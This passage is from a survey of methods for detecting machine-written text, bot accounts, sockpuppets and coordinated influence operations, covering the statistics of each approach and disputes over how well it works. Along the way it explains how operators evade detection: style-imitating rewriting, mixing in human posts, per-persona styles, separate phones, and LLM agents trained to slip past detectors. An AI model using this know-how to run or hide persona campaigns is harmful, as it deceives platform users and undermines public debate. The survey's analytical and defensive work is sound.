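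Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, tuned models to write more like humans in general, and detectors' performance also dropped sharply. On news articles, Binoculars' F1 score, which combines its success on human and machine texts, fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the score a detector would get by giving every text the same label. RADAR, whose training included paraphrased text, held up better. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 93% of the original model's articles and 62% or 32% after tuning, depending on how the researchers chose the training examples.

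Detectors trained on the same kind of text as the test set gave mixed results. One such classifier's score fell only from 1.00 to 0.99 on scientific abstracts, but from 1.00 to 0.52 on news.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built the rewriting system their explanation suggested, designed to imitate a particular person's style and make the text look human to a detector. On single texts, all nine detectors they tried, including the style-based ones, performed close to chance against it.

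Pooling texts restored detection, but the number of texts needed depended on the material. The researchers averaged a detector's scores over all the texts in each account-sized set. The rewritten Reddit comments remained hard to detect in sets of up to about 50, but five texts were enough for blog posts. The system had learned from Reddit, so its informal habits probably stood out on blogs. A repeat with newer models gave the same pattern. For blog posts, the best detector's score at low false positive rates rose from 0.59 on one text to 0.87 on five and 0.98 on ten, while for Reddit it was only 0.68 on ten.

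A platform could need more or fewer than 50 posts per account. The test data held one comment per author, so each "human" set mixed comments from many people, and their individual quirks averaged out. A real person's account has the same quirks throughout, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. But simple averaging may waste evidence that a better method would use. The texts were also short, at about 58 tokens each on Reddit, and longer posts would provide more evidence.

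The attack took 5.64 seconds per text on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.55 seconds for a model tuned to evade a detector. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that this slower speed raises the cost of large campaigns. But the increase is small, since one processor can still rewrite about 15,000 texts a day. Finding good writing samples from the people to be imitated may be a bigger obstacle, though public forums supply plenty.

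Nobody has yet published a test of this attack against the strongest detectors of late 2026. The nine detectors were research tools, and the only language model tested as a judge, Qwen3-14B, did no better than chance even on unaltered machine text. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a frontier model might detect imitations that evaded all nine. But those imitations came from a model with 7 billion parameters, and an operator could also use a stronger one.

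### Accounts and texts that mix human and machine writing

Many accounts mix human and machine-written posts. Suppose a model writes a fraction w of an account's posts and a person writes the rest. The total variation distance between one of its posts, chosen at random, and a human post is then wδ instead of δ. In the worst case, the number of posts needed for detection grows by a factor of 1/w². It quadruples if half the posts are machine-written and rises a hundredfold if a tenth are. An operator can therefore make an account harder to detect by writing some posts by hand, and an ordinary person who sometimes asks a chatbot for help is harder to detect for the same reason.

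A few human posts in a mostly machine-written account do less damage. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that contamination of up to about H² raises the number of texts needed by no more than a constant factor. Since the investigator needs about 1/H² texts, that is roughly one stray text in the whole sample. Beyond that, the test has to assume a particular level of contamination. They construct cases where an estimate that is only slightly too low makes the test fail completely, with its two error rates adding up to nearly 1 however many texts it uses. An estimate that is slightly too high is safe, but can greatly increase the number of texts needed.

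Detectors also do worse when a single text mixes human and machine writing. ARB contains matched versions of the same source texts, some generated directly by a model and others written by a person and then rewritten by a model. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of the directly generated texts but only 15–31% of the rewritten ones. The best models in Desai and colleagues' study did much better on mixed authorship, but they were tested on different texts.

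There is also a point beyond which no amount of text helps. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, locate it under simplified assumptions about how text arises. (This is Saptarshi Chakraborty; the author of the 2023 reply is Souradip Chakraborty.) In their model, each token comes from the machine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from an editor, who may choose anything. For each possible human writer, find the token and context where the machine's probability exceeds the writer's by the largest factor. Let R be the smallest of these factors across all writers, so that it describes the person whom the machine most resembles. Detection is impossible if

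ε ≥ 1 − 1/R

because an editor can then fill in exactly what the machine's text lacks, and the result has the same distribution as that person's writing. If ε is any smaller, some test exists whose errors shrink to nothing as the text gets longer. When R is 1.25, replacing 20% of the tokens is enough to hide the machine. When R is 10, it takes 90%.

The theorem qualifies the claim that detection is always possible with enough text. That claim holds as long as the distributions differ, but editing can remove the difference entirely. However, the theorem assumes that the editor knows both distributions perfectly, which no operator does. It also leaves open how long a text has to be when detection is possible.

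The same researchers measured the effect of much cruder editing. They took machine texts of about 250 tokens and replaced 20% of the text, in randomly placed passages, with human writing. At a false positive rate of 5%, the share that Binoculars caught dropped from 92.0% to 58.8%. The share caught by a threshold on the tokens' average log probability dropped from 62.6% to 9.2%. Much of the loss came from a few human tokens that the scoring model found extremely unlikely, which outweighed all the rest. Limiting how much any one token can count, a method called *clipping*, raised the share that Binoculars caught to 85.7%. Clipping did not improve Binoculars against paraphrasing, which changes the whole text instead of adding a few odd tokens.

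If the human and machine parts come in blocks, an investigator can look for the places where one gives way to the other. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, score each sentence of a document with an ordinary detector and search for shifts in the average score. They prove that the method finds the right number of shifts, with high probability, if

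(gap in average score)² × (length of the shortest block) ≥ constant × (noise in the scores) × log(number of sentences)

where the noise is measured as a variance. If the gap halves, the shortest block has to be four times as long, which is the 1/δ² rule again in another form. The researchers tested the method on documents, but it should also suit an account that a person ran for years and then sold to an operator, with posts in place of sentences. The seller's old posts would even show how that account wrote before the sale. The method would not help with an account where a person and a model take turns from one post to the next, because each block would then be a single post long.

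## Identifying automated accounts and sockpuppets

An account's profile, activity times or links to other accounts can reveal a machine when its writing does not. Researchers have mostly used this evidence to look for *automated accounts*, which software runs wholly or in part. Automation and machine participation only partly overlap. A script that posts headlines is automated but deceives nobody, and the Zurich team submitted its machine-written comments by hand. Finding sockpuppets is a separate task, because it requires showing that two accounts have the same operator.

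### Evidence beyond the text

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara et al., 2017) describes each Twitter account by 1,150 numbers computed from public data. Some come from the profile, such as the account's age, the number of digits in its name and whether it still has the default picture. Others describe the accounts that the account retweets or mentions, the network these links form, the gaps between its tweets, the kinds of words it uses and the emotions it expresses. A script that posts every half hour leaves almost identical gaps, while a person's gaps vary and include a long one at night.

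Operators can adjust many of the features that detectors look for once they know what those features are. According to the survey *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023), bot developers took care to stay below 50 tweets and retweets, a cut-off that some researchers had used to identify bots. Other features are harder to fake. An operator can copy a biography in seconds but can't make a new account ten years old or make real people follow it, though they can buy an old account that already has real followers.

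The platform also has evidence that outsiders cannot see, such as the network address and device behind each login and the phone number or email address used to register. Two accounts that log in from the same phone are probably connected, however differently they write. Operators can hide the connection by giving each account its own phone and network connection, which adds a cost per account. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that operators already use disposable and virtual phones. Platforms keep their detection tools and data secret (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023, *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*), so nearly all published results concern public data. Platforms may detect these accounts better than those results suggest.

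### From labels to a score

Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University, is a supervised detector. Researchers used it more than any other tool to look for bots on Twitter until the platform ended free access to its data in 2023.

The 2017 version used labels from earlier researchers, who had caught about 15,000 bots with *honeypots*, accounts they set up to attract spammers, and had verified about 16,000 other accounts as human. Varol and colleagues collected up to 200 recent tweets by each account and up to 100 that mentioned it, computed the 1,150 numbers and trained a *random forest* on them. This is a collection of decision trees, 100 in this case, each a series of yes-or-no questions learned from a random part of the data. A new account's score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot.

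The forest's AUROC was 0.95 on held-out accounts from the same collection. For a harder test, Varol and colleagues drew 3,000 active accounts, 300 from each tenth of the score range, and had four volunteers label them from their public profiles. The AUROC fell to 0.85 on these accounts. Adding them to the training data raised it to 0.94, but the newer bots still tended to score around 0.6, while the honeypot bots scored around 0.9.

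When two volunteers judged the same account, they agreed only 75% of the time. Each was right about 85% of the time if they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, and less often if they shared misconceptions about what bots look like. The random forest agreed with the volunteers on 79% of accounts, slightly more than they agreed with one another, so these labels could hardly have shown whether another detector was more accurate.

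*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes the fourth version of Botometer, which was trained on 14 sets of labelled accounts and used a separate random forest for each type of bot. Its AUROC on those sets was 0.99. Nearly half of the bots in them came from one collection of accounts that posted links to pornographic sites, while the "political-bots" collection contained 62 accounts.

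A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that an account has a 70% chance of being a bot, because that chance also depends on the base rate. If the base rate is π, and a score is L times as common among bots as among people, Bayes' rule gives

chance of being a bot = πL / (πL + 1 − π)

If a score is ten times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has a 91% chance of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots, 64% when 15% are, and 9% when 1% are. From its third version on, Botometer also provided this probability, assuming that 15% of accounts were bots.

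### Detectors that use the network

*Graph neural networks* make fuller use of the links between accounts. Each account v starts as a list of numbers, h(v), that describes its profile and posts. In each round, the detector updates this list by mixing in the lists of the account's neighbours:

h′(v) = f( W₀ h(v) + Σᵣ Wᵣ × [average of h(u) over neighbours u of type r] )

The sum runs over the types of link, such as following and being followed. The detector learns the matrices W from labelled accounts, and f is a simple nonlinear function. After two rounds, an account's list also reflects its neighbours' neighbours, and a final layer uses the list to classify the account as a bot or a human. The detector BotRGCN works this way.

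Examining the links between accounts helps if operators link their accounts mainly to one another and real people seldom follow them. An account with an ordinary profile may then be identifiable from the accounts it is connected to. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on TwiBot-22, a large collection of labelled Twitter accounts. Five graph-based detectors, which use these links, classified 74–82% of accounts correctly, compared with 70% for one that read only text.

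### The dispute over false alarms

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil checked by hand accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots. They first examined Keller and Klinger's conclusion that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil could not obtain the list of accounts, so they repeated the procedure in May 2019. With the same threshold, Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 52%. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and examined the posts, timing and software of the resulting 109 accounts, none of which was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and long inactivity seemed to be another common reason for a high score.

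In the second case, Dunn and colleagues had counted 197,971 bots among about 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines, and shared their list. Gallwitz and Kreil checked every 1,500th account on it, 132 in all, but 11 no longer existed. Among the remaining 121 accounts, 116 belonged to people, including a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization, and showed no sign of automation. The other five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of science jobs. Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two teams that had checked Botometer's results themselves. One found no bots among 29 flagged accounts, and the other found one among 68.

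They also objected that, by Bayes' rule, choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how common bots are, so researchers who count flagged accounts to estimate the number of bots have already assumed the answer. Correcting the count requires known error rates, and measuring those requires reliably labeled accounts.

Yang and colleagues complained that some critics picked small sets of accounts with unusually many false positives. Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, replied to Gallwitz and Kreil that Botometer is meant to detect any automation, while its critics counted automatic news feeds and accounts that cross-posted through apps as human. In an earlier test, Botometer had flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter, but staff often run such accounts with special software, so they are poor stand-ins for ordinary users. On the German study, Cresci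 and colleagues objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had examined a different set of followers from Keller and Klinger's, looked at only 0.04% of it and ignored suspended accounts.

The sample's small share of the flagged accounts, 0.04%, matters little, because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the population it covers. If none of 109 flagged accounts was a bot, then with 95% confidence at most 2.7% of all the flagged accounts were. That still allows for about 7,300 bots, so the sample doesn't support a firm claim that there were none. The definition of a bot doesn't explain the vaccine result either, since only five of the accounts showed any automation. Even if all 11 missing accounts were also bots, 88% of the sample was human. The objection about different followers is stronger. The procedure flagged 9.9% of party followers in 2017 and 52% in 2019,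 so it was evidently not measuring the same thing both times, and the check therefore cannot show how many people were on Keller and Klinger's own list.

The two cases also reveal different problems. Botometer flagged 3.9% of the accounts that tweeted about vaccines. If hardly any of them were bots, a false positive rate of about 4% explains the whole count, and even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can easily have that rate. This is the base-rate problem again. Among the party followers, however, Botometer flagged half of a population that seems to have been almost entirely human, and a low base rate cannot explain an error that large. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who were on neither side, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts known to be human or automated. They found its scores imprecise, especially in a second language, and so variable over three months that even a cautious threshold produced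 both false positives and false negatives.

### Why labels are the weak point

Botometer's developers and their critics agree that nobody has a reliable list of bots. Researchers can confidently label an account as a bot only if there is some evidence, such as the account falling into a honeypot, its owner declaring it, a vendor selling it as a fake follower, or it linking to known spam sites. A bot that nobody has identified is either missing from the datasets or labeled as human. The bots in benchmarks are therefore largely ones that somebody could already identify.

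Hays and colleagues found that, on one of the most widely used sets of labelled accounts, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy, nearly as well as a deep neural network did. The human accounts in that set had all tweeted the word "earthquake", because the dataset's creators had taken them from a project on natural disasters. A detector can score well on such data by recognising how the accounts were collected. When Hays and colleagues trained detectors on all the datasets except one, the detectors performed poorly on the one left out.

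Cresci and colleagues reply that this bias is unavoidable. Bots come in *botnets*, groups with a common operator, and each botnet has quirks that come from how its operator built it. A representative sample would require a list of all bots, including those their operators have successfully hidden. They also object that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts, and not methods that look for groups of accounts behaving alike. Both sides' arguments support testing a detector on a whole botnet that was absent from its training data, although this test can only use botnets that somebody has found.

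Labels can also be politically biased. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to judge an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on such judgements could learn to flag unpopular views, which would be particularly harmful in a tool meant to protect public debate.

### Accounts that language models write for

The best-known dataset of automated accounts that post machine-generated text comes from *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase typical of ChatGPT's refusals, and found it in tweets from 9,112 accounts. Of 100 that they checked, 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three dubious websites, so Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts in their search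 results that did so. These accounts used stolen photographs and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The text detectors of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts. The search would have missed them if their operator had filtered out the refusals.

Yang and Menczer built the Fox8-23 benchmark by adding 1,140 human accounts from older datasets to a set of bot accounts. The tweets from the human accounts date from years before ChatGPT, so no such model could have written them. But this also means the bots and the humans come from different periods.

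Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the detector *TRACE-Bot* for accounts of this kind. It uses profile data, the account's pattern of activity and the scores that two text detectors give its posts. To measure the pattern, it writes the account's history as a string of letters for original posts, replies and retweets, and checks how far a standard program can compress it. Repetitive behaviour compresses well. The researchers tested TRACE-Bot on Fox8-23 and on BotSim-24, whose bots come from a simulation driven by a language model:

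| Data used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Activity pattern only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The detector did at least as well with profile data alone as with all the data, which suggests the benchmarks are easy. The profile includes the account's creation date, so on Fox8-23 the detector may have learned partly from the difference in periods. On BotSim-24 it may have learned what simulated profiles look like. The posts were less useful, even though the Fox8-23 bots had about 130 each. One reason may be that 38% of those bots' posts were retweets or quotations of other accounts.

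Most of the 11 older detectors Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the simulated botnet. The accuracy of one version of BotRGCN fell from 97% to 66%, although another graph-based detector, CACL, still reached 97%. These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Three versions of BotRGCN scored 57–69% on BotSim-24 in Wang and colleagues' study, but Bu and colleagues reported 90% on the same dataset after training BotRGCN on TwiBot-22.

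Bu and colleagues also simulated a botnet of 1,000 accounts whose links resemble those between people, and mixed it with 1,000 real human accounts. They tested six detectors trained on TwiBot-22. The text-based detector was right 47–51% of the time, no better than guessing, and the five graph-based ones were right 60–77% of the time. The detectors had no examples from the botnet, just as an investigator would have none from a new operator. But the simulated accounts only had to follow one another. On a real platform they would also have to attract human followers, which is harder.

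Detectors that are language models can fail too. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) reports attacks that cut such detectors' accuracy by up to 48%. A defended system that combined several models kept about 86% accuracy, with a false positive rate of about 13%. If 1% of accounts were machines, at most about 7% of the accounts it flagged would be machines, even if it caught every one. The models in these tests had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well a frontier model would judge a whole account.

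### Matching sockpuppets

Investigators look for sockpuppets by comparing the writing style, timing and technical traces of pairs of accounts. The style representations used to detect machine text can also measure how similar two accounts' writing is. Two accounts operated by one person may be active on the same days but never in the same minute, because the person cannot type for both at once. Accounts run by one program may instead post within seconds of each other. Shared technical traces include a common device, network address or recovery phone number.

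Finding sockpuppets by comparing the writing style of every pair of accounts is difficult because there are so many pairs. Among n accounts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 accounts and nearly 50 million for 10,000. If one operator runs 20 of the 10,000 accounts, only 190 pairs are true matches. A style test that wrongly matches only 0.1% of unrelated pairs would still produce about 50,000 false matches. The same test works well for checking a single pair that a moderator already suspects for other reasons, because the chance of wrongly matching that pair is only 0.1%.

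Searching a whole forum therefore takes several kinds of evidence. In this example, the odds that a random pair of accounts has the same operator start at about 1 to 263,000. Yang and Menczer found that 0.2% of pairs in their botnet had replied to each other, compared with 0.016% of pairs among other accounts that had posted the same phrase. A reply is about 12 times as common within the botnet, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 21,000. If the style test catches 90% of true pairs, a match multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 23, so the two accounts still probably have different operators. If half of all sockpuppet pairs share a device and only one unrelated pair in 10,000 does, a shared device raises the odds to more than 200 to 1, but only the platform would have the device data needed to reach that level of confidence.

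Multiplying in this way assumes that the clues are independent for accounts run by different people, but they often aren't. Two friends with the same hobby may write alike, reply to each other and be online at the same hours, and a couple may also share a tablet. The true odds that one person runs both accounts are then lower than the calculation suggests.

Language models make writing style weaker evidence that two accounts have the same operator. An operator can have a model write in a different style for each persona, so that the accounts no longer match. Accounts belonging to two unrelated people may also match only because both people used models from the same company that share a recognisable style.

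## Detecting coordination among accounts

To show that two accounts are sockpuppets of the same operator, an investigator needs strong evidence about that pair. Much weaker evidence per pair can reveal a coordinated group, because a group contains so many pairs. Fifty accounts form 1,225 pairs, and a slight excess of similarity across all of them may be visible even when no single pair looks suspicious. It is difficult, however, to know how much similarity to expect among people acting independently, and the excess can only be measured against that baseline.

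### From shared traces to groups

Most current methods follow a procedure from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, which needs no labelled accounts:

1. Choose a *trace*, meaning some behaviour that accounts can share, such as linking to the same pages, reposting the same posts, using the same words or posting at the same moments.
2. Describe each account by a list of numbers, one for each link, post or word, that records how often the account used it. Items that many accounts use get less weight.
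3. Compute how similar each pair of lists is.
4. Decide which similarities are too high to be chance, and connect those pairs in a network.
5. Extract the groups of connected accounts.

The usual measure in the third step is cosine similarity. For accounts with lists a and b, it is

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

which is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Two accounts that each posted four equally rare links, two of them in common, have a similarity of 0.5.

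Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, applied the procedure to 4.6 million tweets, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023. They used five traces: retweeted accounts, hashtags, links, words and images. For each trace, they dropped items that fewer than five accounts had used and accounts with fewer than five items. They kept only the highest 0.001% of similarity scores, merged the five networks and found 11 groups containing 541 accounts. The groups relied mostly on retweeting the same few accounts and copying and pasting text.

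Detection depends on the fourth step, which selects the pairs of accounts to keep. A rule that keeps the most similar 0.001% of pairs will keep some even if every account is independent. A better rule compares the observed similarity with that expected under a null model, which describes how the accounts would behave if no hidden operator directed them.

### What independent accounts look like

The simplest null model is a set of ordinary accounts. A dispute over whether governments run their influence operations jointly shows its value. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations and reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states. Its case studies paired Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

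Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the comparison for 26 campaigns with control accounts, ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. For every pair of states, they tested whether the two states' operation accounts interacted with or resembled each other more than control accounts did. They allowed for user activity and campaign size, because very active users reply to many accounts and large campaigns offer more posts to reply to.

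None of the 197 tests found a significant excess. The joint Egyptian and Emirati campaign had seemed related to Qatar's in the totals alone, but the *p-value*, the probability of an excess at least that large if operation accounts behaved like the controls, was 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Some states may still have worked together, and the tests could have missed a modest effect because Qatar's campaign had only 29 accounts. But the evidence for the original claim no longer supports it, since ordinary users who discussed the same subjects produced the same patterns.

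Control accounts are not always available, and choosing them by hashtag can make the comparison too broad or too narrow. The alternative is to randomise the data. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) look at two accounts that acted on the same item, for example by reposting the same post. They measure the average wait between one account's action and the other's next one. They then redraw the timestamps at random 100 times and count how often the random average wait is at least as short as the observed one. If that happens r times, the p-value is (r + 1)/101. They combine the p-values for all the items the pair shares with a standard formula, Fisher's method.

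The investigator can run this test without a fixed definition of "at the same time", such as a five-minute window, but still has to decide how to redraw the times. That decision determines what counts as chance.

### A planted block in a noisy matrix

Iannucci and colleagues turn each pair's p-value into a score, −log p − 1, using natural logarithms. This score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 among independent accounts, and a higher average, μ, among coordinated ones. They call μ the signal strength.

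The scores for n accounts can be arranged in a table with n rows and n columns. If one operator runs k of the accounts and their rows are adjacent, the table contains a k × k block of raised scores. In practice the rows are scattered, and the investigator doesn't know which ones to look at. Statisticians had already studied this problem, known as finding a planted submatrix, and Iannucci and colleagues adapted the statisticians' results to coordination.

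Detection is impossible if the signal is below the *information-theoretic boundary*:

μ_IT = min{ √(2 log(n/k)/(k − 1)), √2 n/k² }

Below this threshold, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 0.34 for any test, even with unlimited computing power. This is because there are so many possible groups of k accounts that some innocent group will look coordinated by chance.

A second boundary applies to tests that a computer can finish in a reasonable time. One such test adds up all the scores in the table. Another, the spectral test, computes the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest overall pattern in it. They work above

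μ_sum = √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1)) and μ_spec = √n/(k − 1)

and the *computational boundary*, μ_comp, is the smaller of the two. Detection is "easy" if the signal is above μ_comp and "hard" if it lies between μ_IT and μ_comp.

For a discussion with 10,000 accounts, the last column of the table converts the boundaries into the share of the group's pairs that would have a p-value below 0.05 under the distribution that Iannucci and colleagues assume. Among independent accounts, this share is 5%.

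| Accounts in the group | μ_IT | μ_comp | Pairs with p below 0.05 at the two boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 19% and 62% |
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 13% and 37% |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 8% and 11% |
| 500 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 6% and 6% |

For example, the data contain enough evidence to reveal a group of 50 coordinated accounts when the signal is 1. An investigator could add up the scores within every possible set of 50 accounts and pick the set with the highest total, which works once the signal exceeds about 0.66. But there are more than 10¹³⁵ such sets, too many for any computer to check. The two fast tests would miss the group because they need a signal of at least 2.

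Some of this gap is unsettled. Nobody has proved whether any test works for signals between 0.47 and 0.66. For groups of at least √n accounts (100 here), the claim that no fast test can do much better than μ_comp depends on the planted clique hypothesis, a conjecture that fast algorithms cannot detect certain small, fully connected groups in random networks. For groups as small as 50, "hard" means only that the sum and spectral tests fail, and a better fast test may exist. The gap closes for groups larger than about n^(2/3), or 464 accounts in this example.

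Combining traces should make coordination easier to detect. If a group coordinates equally strongly in M independent traces, adding the scores divides every detection boundary by √M. With seven traces, the spectral test would detect the 50 accounts once their signal in each trace reached about 0.77.

All these boundaries concern whether a group exists. Working out which accounts belong to it is at least as difficult.

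### The test on 26 known operations

Iannucci and colleagues applied the theory to 26 operations that Twitter had identified, each with control accounts. Their seven traces were hashtags, links, mentions, replies to a post, replies to an account, reposts of a post and reposts of an account. Whether theory predicted that detection would be easy depended heavily on the null model:

| How the null model redraws the times | Networks where detection should be easy |
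|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole period of that kind of activity in the data | 84% |
| Evenly over the account's own active period | 81% |
| On the same dates, following the account's usual daily rhythm | 54% |
| From the times when anybody acted on the same item | 36% |

The null models lower in the table attribute more of the similarity to chance. The last one, for instance, allows for people reposting a popular post soon after it appears, but it also attributes some real coordination to chance. Many items in the sample had only two users, and if each had acted once, this model gave a p-value of 1 however quickly one followed the other.

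The spectral method did much better on networks where theory predicted that detection would be easy. Its median F1 score on those networks was 0.39–0.48, depending on the null model, compared with at most 0.04 on networks that theory classed as hard or impossible. F1 combines the share of the returned accounts that belonged to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the method returned. The method did best on reposts of the same post, with a median of 0.62, while the best of 20 earlier methods had reached 0.39 on the same operations. The comparison is not quite equal, because the researchers told the spectral method how many accounts to return, while the earlier methods were scored on whichever of their clusters matched the operation best.

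The boundaries are not exact in practice, however. Under the null model that follows daily rhythms, the spectral method did better than chance on 18 of the 51 networks where detection should have been impossible in theory. The formulas assume a score for every pair, a single uniform group and independent scores, and real data satisfy none of these conditions. Combining traces also helped less than the formula predicts. Most pairs had only one or two traces in common, and different parts of an operation used different traces.

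A dense cluster of accounts is not evidence of an operation, because the researchers' methods found significantly dense groups in nearly every network, including those where the groups had little to do with the operation. With the times spread over each account's active period, ten networks fell in the impossible range. The spectral method's significance test was positive for all ten, but the accounts the method returned never matched the operation better than a random selection would. When the researchers pooled all seven traces, typically only 4–22% of the accounts the method returned belonged to the operation.

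The benchmark may also be unreliable. The two crudest null models recovered the operations best, even though they wrongly treat ordinary daily rhythms as suspicious. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the control accounts were sampled in a way that made them too easy to separate from the operations. The benchmark may also contain only the operations that were poorly hidden, as with labelled bots.

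### Whether influence gives an operation away

The planted-block results seem to support a hopeful argument about machine personas, however human each one looks:

1. To move a debate, an operator's personas must push in the same direction.
2. Accounts that push in the same direction behave more alike than independent accounts do.
3. In a large enough group, even a slight excess of similarity is detectable.
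4. Therefore, an operation large enough to move a debate is detectable.

The third premise follows from the theory, as long as the null model is right. At a signal of 0.5, the fast tests can detect a group of about 170 among 10,000 accounts, or about 1,700 among a million. The required share falls from 1.7% to 0.17%, so an operator who wants to control a fixed share of the accounts becomes easier to detect as the debate grows. But an operation may not need many accounts. The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView used 34, and in a discussion with 10,000 participants, the fast tests would detect a group that small only if nearly half of its pairs had p-values below 0.05.

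A simulation supports the second premise. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 50 agents run by language models on a simulated social network. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. Even when the ten did not know who their teammates were, their posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 among the ordinary users, and the similarity in what they reposted was 0.28, compared with 0.11. Telling the ten who their teammates were raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.31, and letting them agree on a strategy every five rounds raised them to 0.91 and 0.35.

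So a shared goal was enough to create correlation without any plan. But nobody had asked these agents to hide, and all ten had to promote the same hashtag. The comparison group also exaggerates the difference, because half of the ordinary users opposed the candidate. A fairer comparison group would be ordinary users who supported the candidate and wanted to help.

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) built agents that imitated accounts from 20 Twitter campaigns, then trained agents and detectors against each other in turn, which gave the simulated operators a reason to hide. Agents that sought engagement during this training became easier to catch, because they learned the fast, emotional retweeting typical of past campaigns. However, an agent that had learned to attract engagement beforehand kept its lead in engagement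 after it learned to evade detection. Influence and concealment therefore conflicted for only some strategies. The engagement figures came from a predictive model, so they do not show what would have attracted real people. The detectors also judged accounts one at a time.

The first premise is the easiest for an operation to violate. Some operations want to spread distrust, and their personas can do this by arguing both sides. Others can give each persona a different argument and audience, so that one questions a policy's cost and another its fairness. The personas still share an aim, but an investigator who compares their words, links or timing may find few similarities.

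The main objection is that honest agreement also creates correlation. Members of a movement read the same newsletters, repost the same leaders and turn up on the same day. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes coordinated behaviour, which is unusually similar, from coordinated *inauthentic* behaviour, which is also deceptive. Its data on the 2019 British election could show only similarity. Of the 11 groups that Elmas and colleagues found, only three contained the widely amplified misleading claims. The others mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Some may have had a hidden operator, but similarity alone cannot show whether they did.

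Correlation among honest accounts also weakens the third premise, because it adds up across pairs as an operation's signal does. Iannucci and colleagues found that, under the null model that follows daily rhythms, pairs of control accounts scored an average of 0.005 in the median network, whereas a perfect null model would give 0. Since 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, an average of 0.005 would raise their total score by about 250,000. A group of 500 coordinated accounts at the detection boundary would add only about 7,000. The sum test would therefore raise an alarm even with no operator present. To work at that boundary, it would need a null model accurate to within about 0.0001 per pair.

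A large operation that pushes one message in similar ways should leave a visible correlation in its accounts' activity, but a sincere campaign can leave one just as large. To tell them apart, an investigator would at least need to compare the suspected group with people who hold the same views, and then find evidence of who controls the accounts.

### Whether swarms can escape similarity tests

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to evade the usual tests, because agents can use each community's slang and post at varied times. Swarms could also learn to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, which they describe as an imperfect fingerprint, to make attacks harder to carry out.

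*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, argues that a campaign's posts and accounts may each look ordinary, so investigators should study how groups of accounts behave together over time. The paper simulates campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and measures how the campaigns change simulated opinions, but it does not establish whether a detector would find them.

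In the most direct test, *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram. Most of the messages came from channels that covered the 2025 conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel. The researchers then added fictional campaigns to this data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign consisted of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, plus one or four posts that pushed the campaign's message.

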